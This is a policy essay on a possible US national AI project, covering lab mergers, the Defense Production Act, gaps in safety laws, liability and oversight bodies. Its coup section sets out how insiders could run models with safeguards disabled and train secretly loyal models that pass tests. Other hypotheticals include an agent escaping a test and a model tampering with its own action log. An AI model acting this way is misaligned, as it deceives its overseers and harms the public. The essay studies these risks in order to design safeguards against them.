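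The other main argument is security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. They spent a year on the research and visited a data centre with former special forces who specialise in cyberespionage. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes one of their findings, an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could shut down a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. Many replacement parts come mainly from China, which could delay sending them. The public version of the report doesn't explain how the attack works, so outsiders can't check the estimate. OpenAI replied that claims about its own security appeared outdated.

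The Harrises take no position on whether the United States should start a national project. They argue that if one started in existing data centres, China could steal or cripple its work, and that some of those sites may be impossible to secure later. Private labs would also benefit from secure buildings, so the Harrises' findings support public spending on security more than they support merging the labs.

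### Why a merger might not buy time

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought tentatively concludes that merging Western AGI projects into one would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Forethought also doubts that a merger would reduce racing by much, because teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could slow down separate companies.

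A merger would also send China a much stronger signal than another round of private investment. China might respond by merging its own labs, trying harder to steal model weights, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the chip supply. American leaders who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would then find it politically difficult to stop development at the crucial moment, even with a larger lead.

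Epoch AI estimates in *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* that putting American computing power under one organisation would by itself bring scaling forward by about a year. This would add a year to the American lead only if China didn't do the same. It would make AI safer only if the project's managers used that year to proceed more cautiously. Otherwise, dangerous capabilities would arrive a year earlier, when researchers know less about controlling them.

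Competition has some safety benefits that a merger could remove. Rivals have a reason to look for faults in each other's models, and to publish safety research to appear more responsible. They also try different methods, so a hidden flaw in one lab's approach to alignment won't necessarily affect every model the government uses.

A single project can preserve some of this variety if its managers are willing to pay for it. The Manhattan Project worked on two bomb designs. When scientists found in 1944 that the simpler one wouldn't work with plutonium, they could switch to the other because a small group had already started on it. In 1952 the government set up a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, partly to compete with Los Alamos, and the two have reviewed each other's work. But a second AI team would need its own expensive computing power, which a manager in a hurry could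 easily give to the first team.

### How a few people could use AI to seize power

Would-be dictators have usually needed many people to cooperate. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, some of the soldiers he sent to parliament moved slowly and avoided using force. Legislators got inside and voted against the decree less than three hours after he announced it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection by replacing the people who might refuse. Forethought also published this paper, so it isn't independent support for Forethought's view of a merger.

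A seizure of power from inside a national project might go like this:

1. The project's leaders keep its best model for themselves. They lose no customers by doing so, because nobody else in the country sells anything as good. If the project is classified, the restriction looks normal.
2. A few of them run thousands of copies of the model with its safeguards and monitoring turned off. The copies plan strategy, find weaknesses in military networks, write propaganda and design weapons. This work would once have taken thousands of skilled people, any of whom could have refused or warned someone.
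3. The group makes other AI systems loyal to it. A president could do this openly, by ordering developers to build military AI that obeys him even when his orders are illegal. An insider could do it secretly, by training a model to behave well in every test but serve one person when the time comes.
4. The disloyal model helps to build its successors and trains the same secret loyalty into them. The armed forces and civilian agencies install these newer models.
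5. During a crisis, the group ignores a court ruling or shuts the legislature. The AI systems that run drones, surveillance and communications help it, and there are too few human soldiers left in the right places to stop it.

Armies in 2026 still need people to fuel, arm and repair their machines, so nobody could carry out the whole plan yet. But a group might not need every step. Exclusive access to a model that is very good at hacking or political strategy could help an elected leader weaken courts and rig elections long before AI could replace an army.

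Aschenbrenner argues for a national project partly because he fears that the head of a private lab could overthrow the government. He trusts officials more because the constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained them for centuries. But he also notes that a lab's chief executive might not need employees' help with a coup, because AI would have replaced most of them. The same reasoning applies to a president whose weapons no longer need soldiers, so the old restraints would be weakest in the future that Aschenbrenner expects.

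The leader of a private lab who tried to seize power would at least face rival labs with similar models, and a government with an army. The leaders of a national project would already be part of that government, and there would be no rival lab with the skill to find secret loyalties in their models. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to share their best capabilities with several independent groups, and to train models to refuse to help with coups. A merger would make the sharing much harder. Training models to refuse may conflict with what governments want to buy, since the D.C. Circuit accepted the refusals trained into Claude as a reason to exclude it from Pentagon systems.

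### What could a president compel?

A president who didn't want to wait for Congress would probably turn to the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argues that the Act's reach depends on what the government demands. The last row of the table below goes beyond his analysis.

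| Demand | Argument for the government | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the government before other customers | Agencies do this regularly | Little dispute |
| Supply a model without the company's limits on its use | The president may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary | The limits are part of the product, and the company sells no version without them |
| Retrain a model to remove its safeguards | The act covers the "development" of critical technology | This is a new product, and the order may violate free speech |
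| Merge the labs or take them over | None in the act today | Congress let the power to requisition property lapse in 1953 |

Agencies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) think the act lets them force a company to accept a contract for something it doesn't normally make. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest court, who replies that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to allow this. The Supreme Court has also been sceptical of officials who claim enormous powers under vague laws, and it recently used that principle to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. But the act's wording on conditions is very broad, and presidents have hardly used that power since the Korean War, so courts have had few chances to narrow it. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s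 Anthropic ultimatum* said that no government had used the act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe.

A company that disobeyed an order would risk criminal penalties, so it would probably comply under protest and ask a court for an emergency ruling. Rozenshtein points out that the government may not need to win, because even an uncertain threat can change a company's behaviour.

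A takeover would be harder still. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War. A president who wanted a true merger would need either a new law or the labs' consent.

The Defense Production Act might help labs slow down or pause together without merging, if officials accepted that doing so served national defence. One of its provisions lets companies make government-approved agreements for national defence and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. FEMA used this provision in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

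The future of the Defense Production Act is uncertain. Phillips (2026) reports in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that it was due to expire in December 2026, although Trump had named it among the existing laws that could rein in dangerous AI. Grabow (2026) objects in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to subsidise industries they favour. A president could stretch that meaning to cover AI more easily than most industries, because AI has military uses.

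### Who wants nationalization?

The most prominent proposals of 2026 would change who owns the labs without merging them. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% public stake in the major AI companies, and Trump said that on economics the two of them "aren't that far apart", as the Competitive Enterprise Institute notes with alarm in *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*. Such a stake might spread the profits from AI more fairly, but the labs would still be racing each other.

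Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Thierer argues more broadly that every major technological revolution leads to calls for political control in the name of safety, security or jobs. That pattern is real, but it doesn't show that government control of AI would be a mistake. People made similar calls about nuclear weapons, and few would now prefer private companies to own them.

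Some executives take the possibility of nationalization seriously. Alex Karp runs Palantir, a software company that works closely with the military. In June 2026 he said that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize", Fortune (2026) reported. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that Sam Altman has said building AGI might be better as a government project. But Futurism quotes him telling the public that nationalization didn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory".

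That autumn the White House moved in a different direction, announcing on September 29 an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president presented this as working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

### Apollo or Manhattan?

A government can run a large programme openly, even while racing a rival. The United States was racing the Soviet Union when NASA, a civilian agency, ran the Apollo programme, which put Americans on the Moon. NASA spread the work across some 20,000 companies and universities. In January 1967 a fire in a capsule filled with pure oxygen killed three astronauts during a ground test. NASA's review board published its findings within three months, Congress held hearings, and engineers redesigned the capsule before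 astronauts flew in it.

Soviet officials had hidden a similar accident. Valentin Bondarenko, a trainee cosmonaut, died in 1961 after a fire in an oxygen-rich chamber, and the public didn't learn of it until 1986. American engineers already knew that oxygen made fires worse, so news of his death might not have saved the Apollo crew. But it would have been a vivid warning to people who had grown used to the danger.

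An Apollo-style AI programme could pay universities, companies and public laboratories to build and study models, keep the weights secure, and publish most safety findings. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* gives a reason this might satisfy a government. If AI is an ingredient in thousands of products, as most military technologies are, a state can keep its own weapons secret without controlling the whole industry. The argument is weaker if one stolen model could do most of what the state's weapons do.

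Apollo had one director and a government budget but relatively little secrecy, while Los Alamos and Livermore combined government money and strict secrecy with some competition. These cases help to separate three things that people often combine when they discuss a national project:

| Effect | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| Labs can't easily refuse the government's demands | State money |
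| Work continues after investors leave | State money |
| Domestic labs stop racing each other | Centralisation, or rules that bind every lab |
| One flawed method affects every leading model | Centralisation |
| Nobody outside can check for secret loyalties | Centralisation and secrecy together |
| Faults stay hidden for years | Secrecy |
| A rival state speeds up | The size and publicity of the effort, whoever pays |

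Forethought suggests two designs that stop short of a full merger. One is a central project that only trains and tests basic models, then shares versions close to the best with companies that adapt and sell them. The other keeps the labs separate but requires each to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. If the central body could actually refuse, the second design could provide most of the extra time Aschenbrenner wants while leaving rivals to check each other.

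Falling commercial returns would make either design harder to sustain. Forethought's researchers point out that if AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, a second project can enter the market and still cover its costs. Without those earnings, the state has to pay for every duplicate training run. A treasury looking for savings could then push the labs to merge, even if nobody in government had concluded that one project was safer.

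## Which safety laws would no longer apply?

A law that covers every lab can slow them all down without merging them, but only if it still covers labs whose funding changes. The three AI safety laws that matter most are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Legislators wrote all three mainly with companies that sell AI in mind.

### Whom the three laws miss

SB 53 covers two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Gantt, a Harvard law student, cites estimates in an analysis of the act that only a handful of labs, such as OpenAI, meet both tests.

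Every frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and publish a short report when it releases a new model. Only large developers have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and manage the catastrophic risks of models they use internally. The fines of up to $1 million per violation also apply only to large developers. A lab with no revenue that hid an incident would break the law, but the state would need another statute to punish it.

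Money from investors isn't revenue, so Safe Superintelligence could spend billions of dollars on computing power and stay in the lower tier. The affiliates rule would cover a lab owned by a founder's profitable company, but probably not one the founder funded by selling shares.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, even if they had no sales. It also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to replace the spending test with California's revenue test and drop the prohibition.

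The EU's AI Act has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risk and report serious incidents. However, Article 2 covers *models* only when a developer places them on the market, while it covers AI *systems* (models plus the software that lets people use them) as soon as someone puts them into service. A lab that never sells its model can argue that the duties for models don't apply.

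In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) thinks this argument is weaker than it looks. A lab that uses its own model usually builds it into a system, such as a coding agent for its staff. Under recital 97, an explanatory passage in the act, the model then counts as being on the market. The act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, but not AI for product-oriented research once it is in service. Pistillo borrows a test from EU chemicals law, which limits "scientific" research to controlled experiments with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model trained to study deception but not a huge system used to build the lab's next model.

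Pistillo accepts that the question is still open. Recital 97 also exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. That could well describe a lab with no customers. The act also applies only where there is some link to the EU, such as staff who use the system there, so a lab could avoid the act by working elsewhere.

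The act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. A model that a company sells to both banks and armies is still covered as a commercial product, but a system built only for an intelligence agency is not. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports similar exclusions in other countries. Governments often regulate these uses through unpublished rules, so outsiders can't tell whether any rules exist.

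| Duty | Commercial lab | Rich lab with no revenue | Classified US government programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework (SB 53, RAISE) | Yes | No | Not the agency; a contractor only if its revenue is large enough |
| Manage risks from internal use (SB 53) | Yes | No | Not the agency; a contractor only if its revenue is large enough |
| Report critical incidents to California (SB 53) | Yes, or face a fine | Yes, but with no fine under the act | Not the agency; a contractor, unless its federal contract conflicts |
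| Evaluate and reduce systemic risk (EU AI Act) | Yes, if it sells in the EU | Disputed, and only with a link to the EU | No, if the use is exclusively military or for national security |

The last column depends on who does the work. Contractors run the American nuclear weapons laboratories, so a secret AI programme might also legally be a private company. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court restated the rule that states can't directly regulate federal agencies, but can regulate federal contractors like any other company unless Congress says otherwise. During the Second World War, for example, Pennsylvania could enforce its milk prices against a dairy that supplied an army camp.

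SB 53 would therefore still bind a large lab that did secret work for the Pentagon, but the act has other gaps besides its exclusion of lawful federal activity. A lab may remove passages from its published documents to protect national security. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so an agency might be able to use a secrecy clause to block an incident report to California.

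Commercial labs could lose some of these duties too. In December 2025 President Trump set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase a state's AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress can override those laws, though an executive order alone can't. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal that would bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, while requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

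### What would a victim have to prove?

Liability law, which determines who pays after an accident, has no revenue threshold. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. Her family would have to prove different things depending on who ran the test.

| Who ran the test | What the family must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial lab | The lab was careless, and this caused the death | Tracing the harm to the lab's decisions |
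| Lab with no revenue | The same | Fewer published promises to use as evidence |
| Government contractor | The same, and the contractor must fail to show that it was following the government's instructions | The instructions may be secret |
| Federal agency | An employee was careless, and the careless act wasn't a policy choice | Officials may have broken no specific rule |

If the family sued a commercial lab, they could demand internal documents. SB 53 doesn't let victims sue for a violation, but a lab that ignored its own safety framework would look careless to a jury. McDermott warns companies that the government's voluntary testing arrangements could also evolve into a "standard of care", so a lab that skipped them might seem negligent. A lab with no revenue faces the same law, though it may have spent most of its investors' money by the time a court orders it to pay.

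A government contractor has an extra defence, which comes from a helicopter crash. In 1983 David Boyle, a Marine pilot, survived a crash into the sea off Virginia but drowned because he couldn't get out. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, while the government's contract required it to open outward. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a contractor isn't liable for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

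1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't.

This defence fits frontier AI poorly, because nobody can yet specify precisely how a model will behave. The U.S. Supreme Court also noted in *Hencely* that the defence generally doesn't cover stock products, or defects the specifications didn't address. A lab that sold the Pentagon its ordinary model could therefore rarely use the defence. But if the Pentagon had ordered the lab to remove certain refusals, and removing them caused the death, the defence would be much stronger.

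The third condition gives a lab a good reason to tell officials about known dangers. But it covers only dangers the lab knows about, so a lab that tests less has less to disclose.

*Hencely* concerned a 2016 bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, in which a Taliban operative working for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor, killed five people. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him properly. The Court ruled 6–3 that an injured soldier, Winston Hencely, could pursue his claim against Fluor because the military hadn't ordered or authorised the conduct he was suing over. By the same reasoning, a lab that let a model escape from a test environment it had promised to keep sealed could not use its work for the Pentagon as a defence.

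Justice Samuel Alito objected that such trials could expose sensitive documents and put military decisions before a jury. Congress may agree with him. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) notes that Congress could give contractors more protection, as it did for those that helped test atomic weapons.

The history of those tests is discouraging for victims. Beginning in 1951, explosions in Nevada spread radioactive dust over nearby towns. In 1984 Congress redirected claims against the contractors to the government. That year a federal judge ruled that the government should compensate ten people in a large group of cancer cases. An appeals court overturned the award in 1987 because decisions about the tests' safety were policy choices. Congress finally set up a compensation fund in 1990.

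The Defense Production Act also protects contractors. The official text on GovInfo bars damages for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If an order made a lab serve the Pentagon first, and a hospital received a security tool late as a result, the hospital probably couldn't sue. A careless mistake in building the tool is different, because the order didn't require the mistake, though a lab with a very short deadline might still argue that the rush caused it.

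The shield doesn't require the government to pay instead. Manufacturers of Agent Orange, a toxic herbicide that the military used in Vietnam, settled with veterans for $180 million in 1984. Two of the manufacturers had worked under Defense Production Act orders and sought reimbursement from the government, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1996.

If a federal agency ran the test itself, the family would face sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the government without its consent. Congress gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. The act excludes claims over policy choices, wartime combat and injuries in foreign countries, and it allows neither a jury nor punitive damages. In 1950 the Supreme Court ruled that the act also doesn't cover soldiers injured in the course of their service.

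The family's best hope would be to show that officials broke a specific, mandatory rule. In 1988 the Supreme Court let another family sue the government after their baby caught polio from a vaccine, because they alleged that officials had licensed it without required test data. A written rule that every dangerous test must run on a disconnected network could support a similar lawsuit. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires controllable AI, but officials could say that how to achieve this is a policy choice, so an agency that keeps its safety rules vague is harder to sue.

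Even a strong case can fail if the evidence is secret. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can ask a court to exclude evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, even in a lawsuit between private parties. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in 1953, in a case brought by widows who wanted the accident report on a B-29 crash. Judges sometimes dismiss a whole case on this ground, as they did when Khalid El-Masri, a German citizen whom the CIA had imprisoned by mistake, sued a former CIA director and several companies.

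A contractor may also be unable to defend itself fairly because the specifications it needs to show the court may be classified. A judge may dismiss the case for that reason. The family would then get nothing, even if the specifications would have proved their claim.

### Could a lawsuit or a ban reach the government?

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

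A private plaintiff can sue under California's unfair competition law before a catastrophe happens, but only if it has lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging. In 2023 the state's supreme court accepted that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff to fight the practice. The nonprofits still have to persuade a judge that building powerful AI is an unfair business practice and that a court should stop a whole line of research, though judges usually leave such large decisions to legislators.

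This route couldn't stop a federal agency, because California can't regulate one. It could in principle be used against a contractor, but the contractor would have a strong defence if it was doing exactly what the government had validly ordered. A lab with no customers could also dispute whether its research was a business practice. If the nonprofits won, they might leave the government as the only American frontier developer.

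Congress has more power than a California court. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar has since said that banning AI that builds better AI, a narrower measure, is a priority for the next Congress.

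The bill lapses if this Congress doesn't pass it before ending in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats after the midterm elections. That is enough to pass a new bill in the House, but well short of the 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes needed to override a veto if every member votes.

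A federal ban can apply to the government's own programme, but the text should name federal agencies, because courts presume that the word "person" in a federal statute doesn't include the government. In 1984 Congress barred American intelligence agencies from supporting rebels in Nicaragua. Staff of the president's National Security Council supported them anyway, and some officials later argued that the ban didn't cover the council because it wasn't an intelligence agency.

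Even if the ban named the agencies, it would still be unclear who would enforce it. The Justice Department answers to the president, so it would be unlikely to prosecute officials for running a programme the president had ordered.

### Which gaps could better wording close?

Lawmakers use size thresholds to spare small businesses from paperwork they can't afford, and because revenue is easier to check than risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a federal labour law that exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from some record-keeping.

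California's computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations already excludes small businesses. An Nvidia H100 chip working at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so reaching the threshold takes roughly 70 million chip-hours, which cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. The revenue test therefore mostly exempts organisations that can afford to comply.

California and New York could fix this by covering any frontier developer whose revenue or annual spending on computing power exceeds $500 million. California could also apply its fines to every frontier developer by deleting the word "large" from the penalty clause. SB 53 gives the state a chance to make changes, since it requires the state's technology department to recommend updated definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that.

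The EU could settle most of the dispute about internal models by covering models that developers put into service as well as those they place on the market. It should keep a narrow exemption for controlled research, because safety researchers sometimes have to train a badly behaved model to study it. The military exclusion would be much harder to remove, because the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state.

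The contractor defence also has a sensible purpose. The military sometimes accepts a more dangerous design because it works better in combat, and contractors would charge the government more if they had to pay for the resulting harm. Congress could keep this protection and still pay victims from a public fund, without making them prove that anyone was careless.

If Congress created a national AI project, it could also decide at the start whether victims may sue it. The founding statute of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, lets it "sue and be sued". In 2013 Gary Thacker's boat hit a power line that the Authority's workers were raising from a river, injuring him and killing his passenger. The Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the Authority couldn't claim the Federal Tort Claims Act's exception for policy choices. A similar clause would help the hospital patient's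 family if the project's work resembled a company's. But the Court left room for immunity in governmental work, and a secret weapons programme would probably qualify.

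## Which checks could still reach a secret or state-run programme?

State laws can't bind a federal AI programme, and courts can rarely reach one, so most of the remaining checks are inside the government. Some of the people who run those checks can read almost any secret, but few can stop a programme.

| Check | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | What officials tell them in closed hearings or hand over on demand | Funding |
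| Inspectors general | Their own agency's documents and staff, unless its head blocks the inquiry | Nothing directly |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Programmes that Congress asks it to audit, but little intelligence work | Nothing directly |
| Purchasing officials | What the contract lets them inspect | Delivery and payment |
| Outside experts with clearances | What the agency that hired them chooses to share | Nothing directly |

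### Congress and its watchdogs

Congress can end a programme by refusing to fund it. In 2003 it defunded the Pentagon office behind Total Information Awareness, a plan to search huge amounts of personal data for signs of terrorism. But a classified annex let some of the work continue, and reporters later found that several projects had moved to a research office at the NSA.

Members also need to know what they are paying for. Most of those who voted money for the atomic bomb did not know the project existed. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war production, agreed not to look into the project's huge plant in Washington state because the war secretary asked him not to.

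The intelligence committees hear about many secret programmes in closed session, but a member may have to judge a technical subject without help. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NSA began monitoring some Americans' communications without warrants, and the White House told only a few members of Congress. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to the vice president in 2003 that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't evaluate the programme without consulting his staff, but the programme continued. A senator who had to assess a model's deceptive behaviour without staff help would probably do no better.

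Even when inspectors general get results, those results may not last. In 2004 the CIA's inspector general reported that some interrogators had used unauthorised methods. The agency's director suspended its harshest techniques, but interrogators were using some of them again within months. The defence secretary can also block an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general, and the Director of National Intelligence can block one by the intelligence community's inspector general.

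A president can remove inspectors general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in one night, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled the dismissals illegal that September but didn't reinstate anyone, because Trump could have given notice and dismissed them again.

GAO has more protection, since it belongs to Congress and a president can't fire its head. But it works only when a committee asks or a law requires it to, according to its *Acting U.S. Comptroller General*. David Walker, then the head of GAO, told senators in 2008 that the agency had office space at the NSA but didn't use it because nobody in Congress was requesting work there. The intelligence agencies' rules also keep GAO away from most of their core activities.

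GAO has had only an acting head since December 30, 2025. A congressional commission suggests candidates for the 15-year post, then the president nominates someone and the Senate votes. Filling the last two vacancies took about two years or more, according to Roll Call's *GAO chief's pending exit tees up battle for a successor* (2025). Trump nominated Eric Ueland in November 2026, according to the U.S. Senate's *Nominations in Committee (Civilian)*. Ueland held senior jobs in the Senate and in Trump's first administration. Trump had earlier picked him for the top management post at the White House budget office, which has often been at odds with GAO, Roll Call's *Veteran GOP aide gets nod for a top slot* (2025) reported. He would bring experience of both Congress and the executive branch, but he would be auditing a president he has worked for.

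### Buyers and outside experts

A purchasing official can refuse a product that doesn't work. From July 2023 the Pentagon refused delivery of new F-35 fighters for a year because the software for an upgrade wasn't finished. It then accepted jets with a partial version that wasn't ready for combat, and withheld some of the payment. An agency could similarly refuse to pay for a model until it passed a test of whether people could correct it. However, the agency also wants the model soon, and it may drop the condition. If the government builds the model itself, there may be no contract to enforce.

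Scientists with security clearances can supply the expertise that a senator lacks. A group called JASON, mostly academics, has done classified studies for the US government since 1960. In 2006 it reviewed research on how plutonium ages and found that the cores of most American nuclear weapons should last at least 100 years, which weakened the case for rushing to make new cores. But JASON depends on agencies for its questions and its money. The Pentagon ended its main contract with the group in 2019, and JASON survived because the nuclear weapons agency took over as its sponsor.

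It helps if the experts work for someone other than the agency they are examining. The three physicists whose 1990 report led to safer nuclear weapons did their study for the House Armed Services Committee, so the Pentagon couldn't cancel it.

### The safety board for nuclear weapons plants

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) is a permanent body of outside experts with legal rights of access. It oversees about 100 facilities at ten Energy Department sites, where workers process plutonium, assemble weapons and store radioactive waste. Congress created it in 1988. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), the department had long put production ahead of safety, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had made lawmakers doubt that it could supervise itself.

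DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023) reproduces the law that gives the Board its powers. The Board has five civilian members, with no more than three from one party and none with significant financial ties to the Department of Energy. They can subpoena witnesses, station inspectors at any site and require the energy secretary to report on a problem, even if the answer is classified. The secretary may withhold information only from someone who lacks a clearance or doesn't need the information for their work, but the secretary also grants the clearances, which weakens this protection. The Board and the secretary must both tell Congress about every written request the secretary refuses.

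The Board can recommend a change but can't order one. It sends the secretary a draft and waits up to 30 days for comments. After the Board publishes the final version, the secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it, and must explain any final rejection to Congress. If the secretary accepts, the department has 90 days to write a plan and a year to carry it out. These deadlines add up to more than 17 months, and the law allows extensions. If the danger is imminent or severe, the recommendation goes to the president, who decides.

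The law also bars the Board from reviewing the safety of the weapons themselves and from delaying the construction of a new plant. An AI board with the same limits could inspect the data centre but not the model.

The Board cannot give orders, but its advice has improved safety. In 2009 it warned that an earthquake and fire at PF-4, the plutonium building at Los Alamos, could expose people outside the site to more than 100 times the department's guideline dose of radiation. The department accepted the recommendation, removed flammable material and strengthened the building. But some problems have persisted, and the Board was still reporting on PF-4's safety in October 2025, according to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025).

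Much of the Board's work is questioning assumptions. The designers of a planned plutonium plant in South Carolina assumed workers would see or smell a spill or fire and get out before radiation reached them. The Board pointed out that other plutonium plants didn't rely on this, and demanded a written explanation. GAO counted 20 letters from the Board about safety issues in the 2024 financial year, half of which required the department to report back. The Board also publishes its inspectors' weekly reports, so people who live near a secret site can learn something about its faults.

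Officials have tried to weaken the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. In 2017 its chairman, Sean Sullivan, privately proposed abolishing it. The next year the Energy Department issued an order restricting the Board's access to facilities that the Department had placed in lower hazard categories. Congress responded in 2019 by amending the law so that the Board's access doesn't depend on a facility's hazard category.

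Vacancies have done more damage. The Board needs three members for a quorum, which it lost when its chair retired on January 31, 2025 (DNFSB, 2025). For a year after that, the law let the acting chairman keep making recommendations if another member agreed. But his term ended in October, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member, so there was no second member to agree to a recommendation. That authority expired in January 2026. Board officials had told GAO that they would then be unable to issue formal recommendations, though their technical staff would continue to work.

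As of October 2025, Trump had nominated nobody to the Board since returning to office, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). In mid-November 2026, the U.S. Senate still listed no Board nominee waiting in committee. This may be neglect rather than hostility. The Board also lacked a quorum for nine months under President Biden, and Exchange Monitor's *White House again seeking $45 million for DNFSB* (2026) reports that the Trump administration requested more money for the Board than Congress had provided. Whatever the motive, a president can disable a safety board by not nominating members, without abolishing it or cutting its budget.

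### How a warning would travel through a government AI project

Hastings-Woodhouse wants a national AI project to have a board that can give orders. Suppose an engineer on such a project discovers, during the last stage of training, that a model has tampered with the record of its own actions. Under this design, the warning would travel as follows:

1. The engineer asks a designated senior colleague to stop the training run. That colleague stays away from the model while on duty, so the model has no chance to manipulate them.
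2. Within an hour, the engineer explains the halt in writing to the project's compliance and risk-monitoring teams. The risk monitors estimate the chance of a catastrophe and are separate from the people who manage the risk.
3. If the threat seems credible, the report reaches the board and a senior official in the executive branch within a few more hours.
4. The board, made up of civilian technical experts, decides whether to extend the pause.
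5. Before training resumes, the technical team must give the board a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is below an agreed limit.

The emergency messages would use a system like CRITIC, which carries urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

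Teams would file some reports even if nobody had noticed a danger. These would be due every few months, whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list, and whenever effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, rose by a set amount. In 2025, OpenAI's framework called for new tests at every doubling of effective computing power, Anthropic's at every fourfold rise and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold rise. A 64-fold rise would lead to six, three and two rounds of tests respectively.

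The board would also vote before training began, after its first main stage, before staff used the model and before the model got access to more systems. Each approval would need a supermajority. An internal audit team would check how the project managed its risks.

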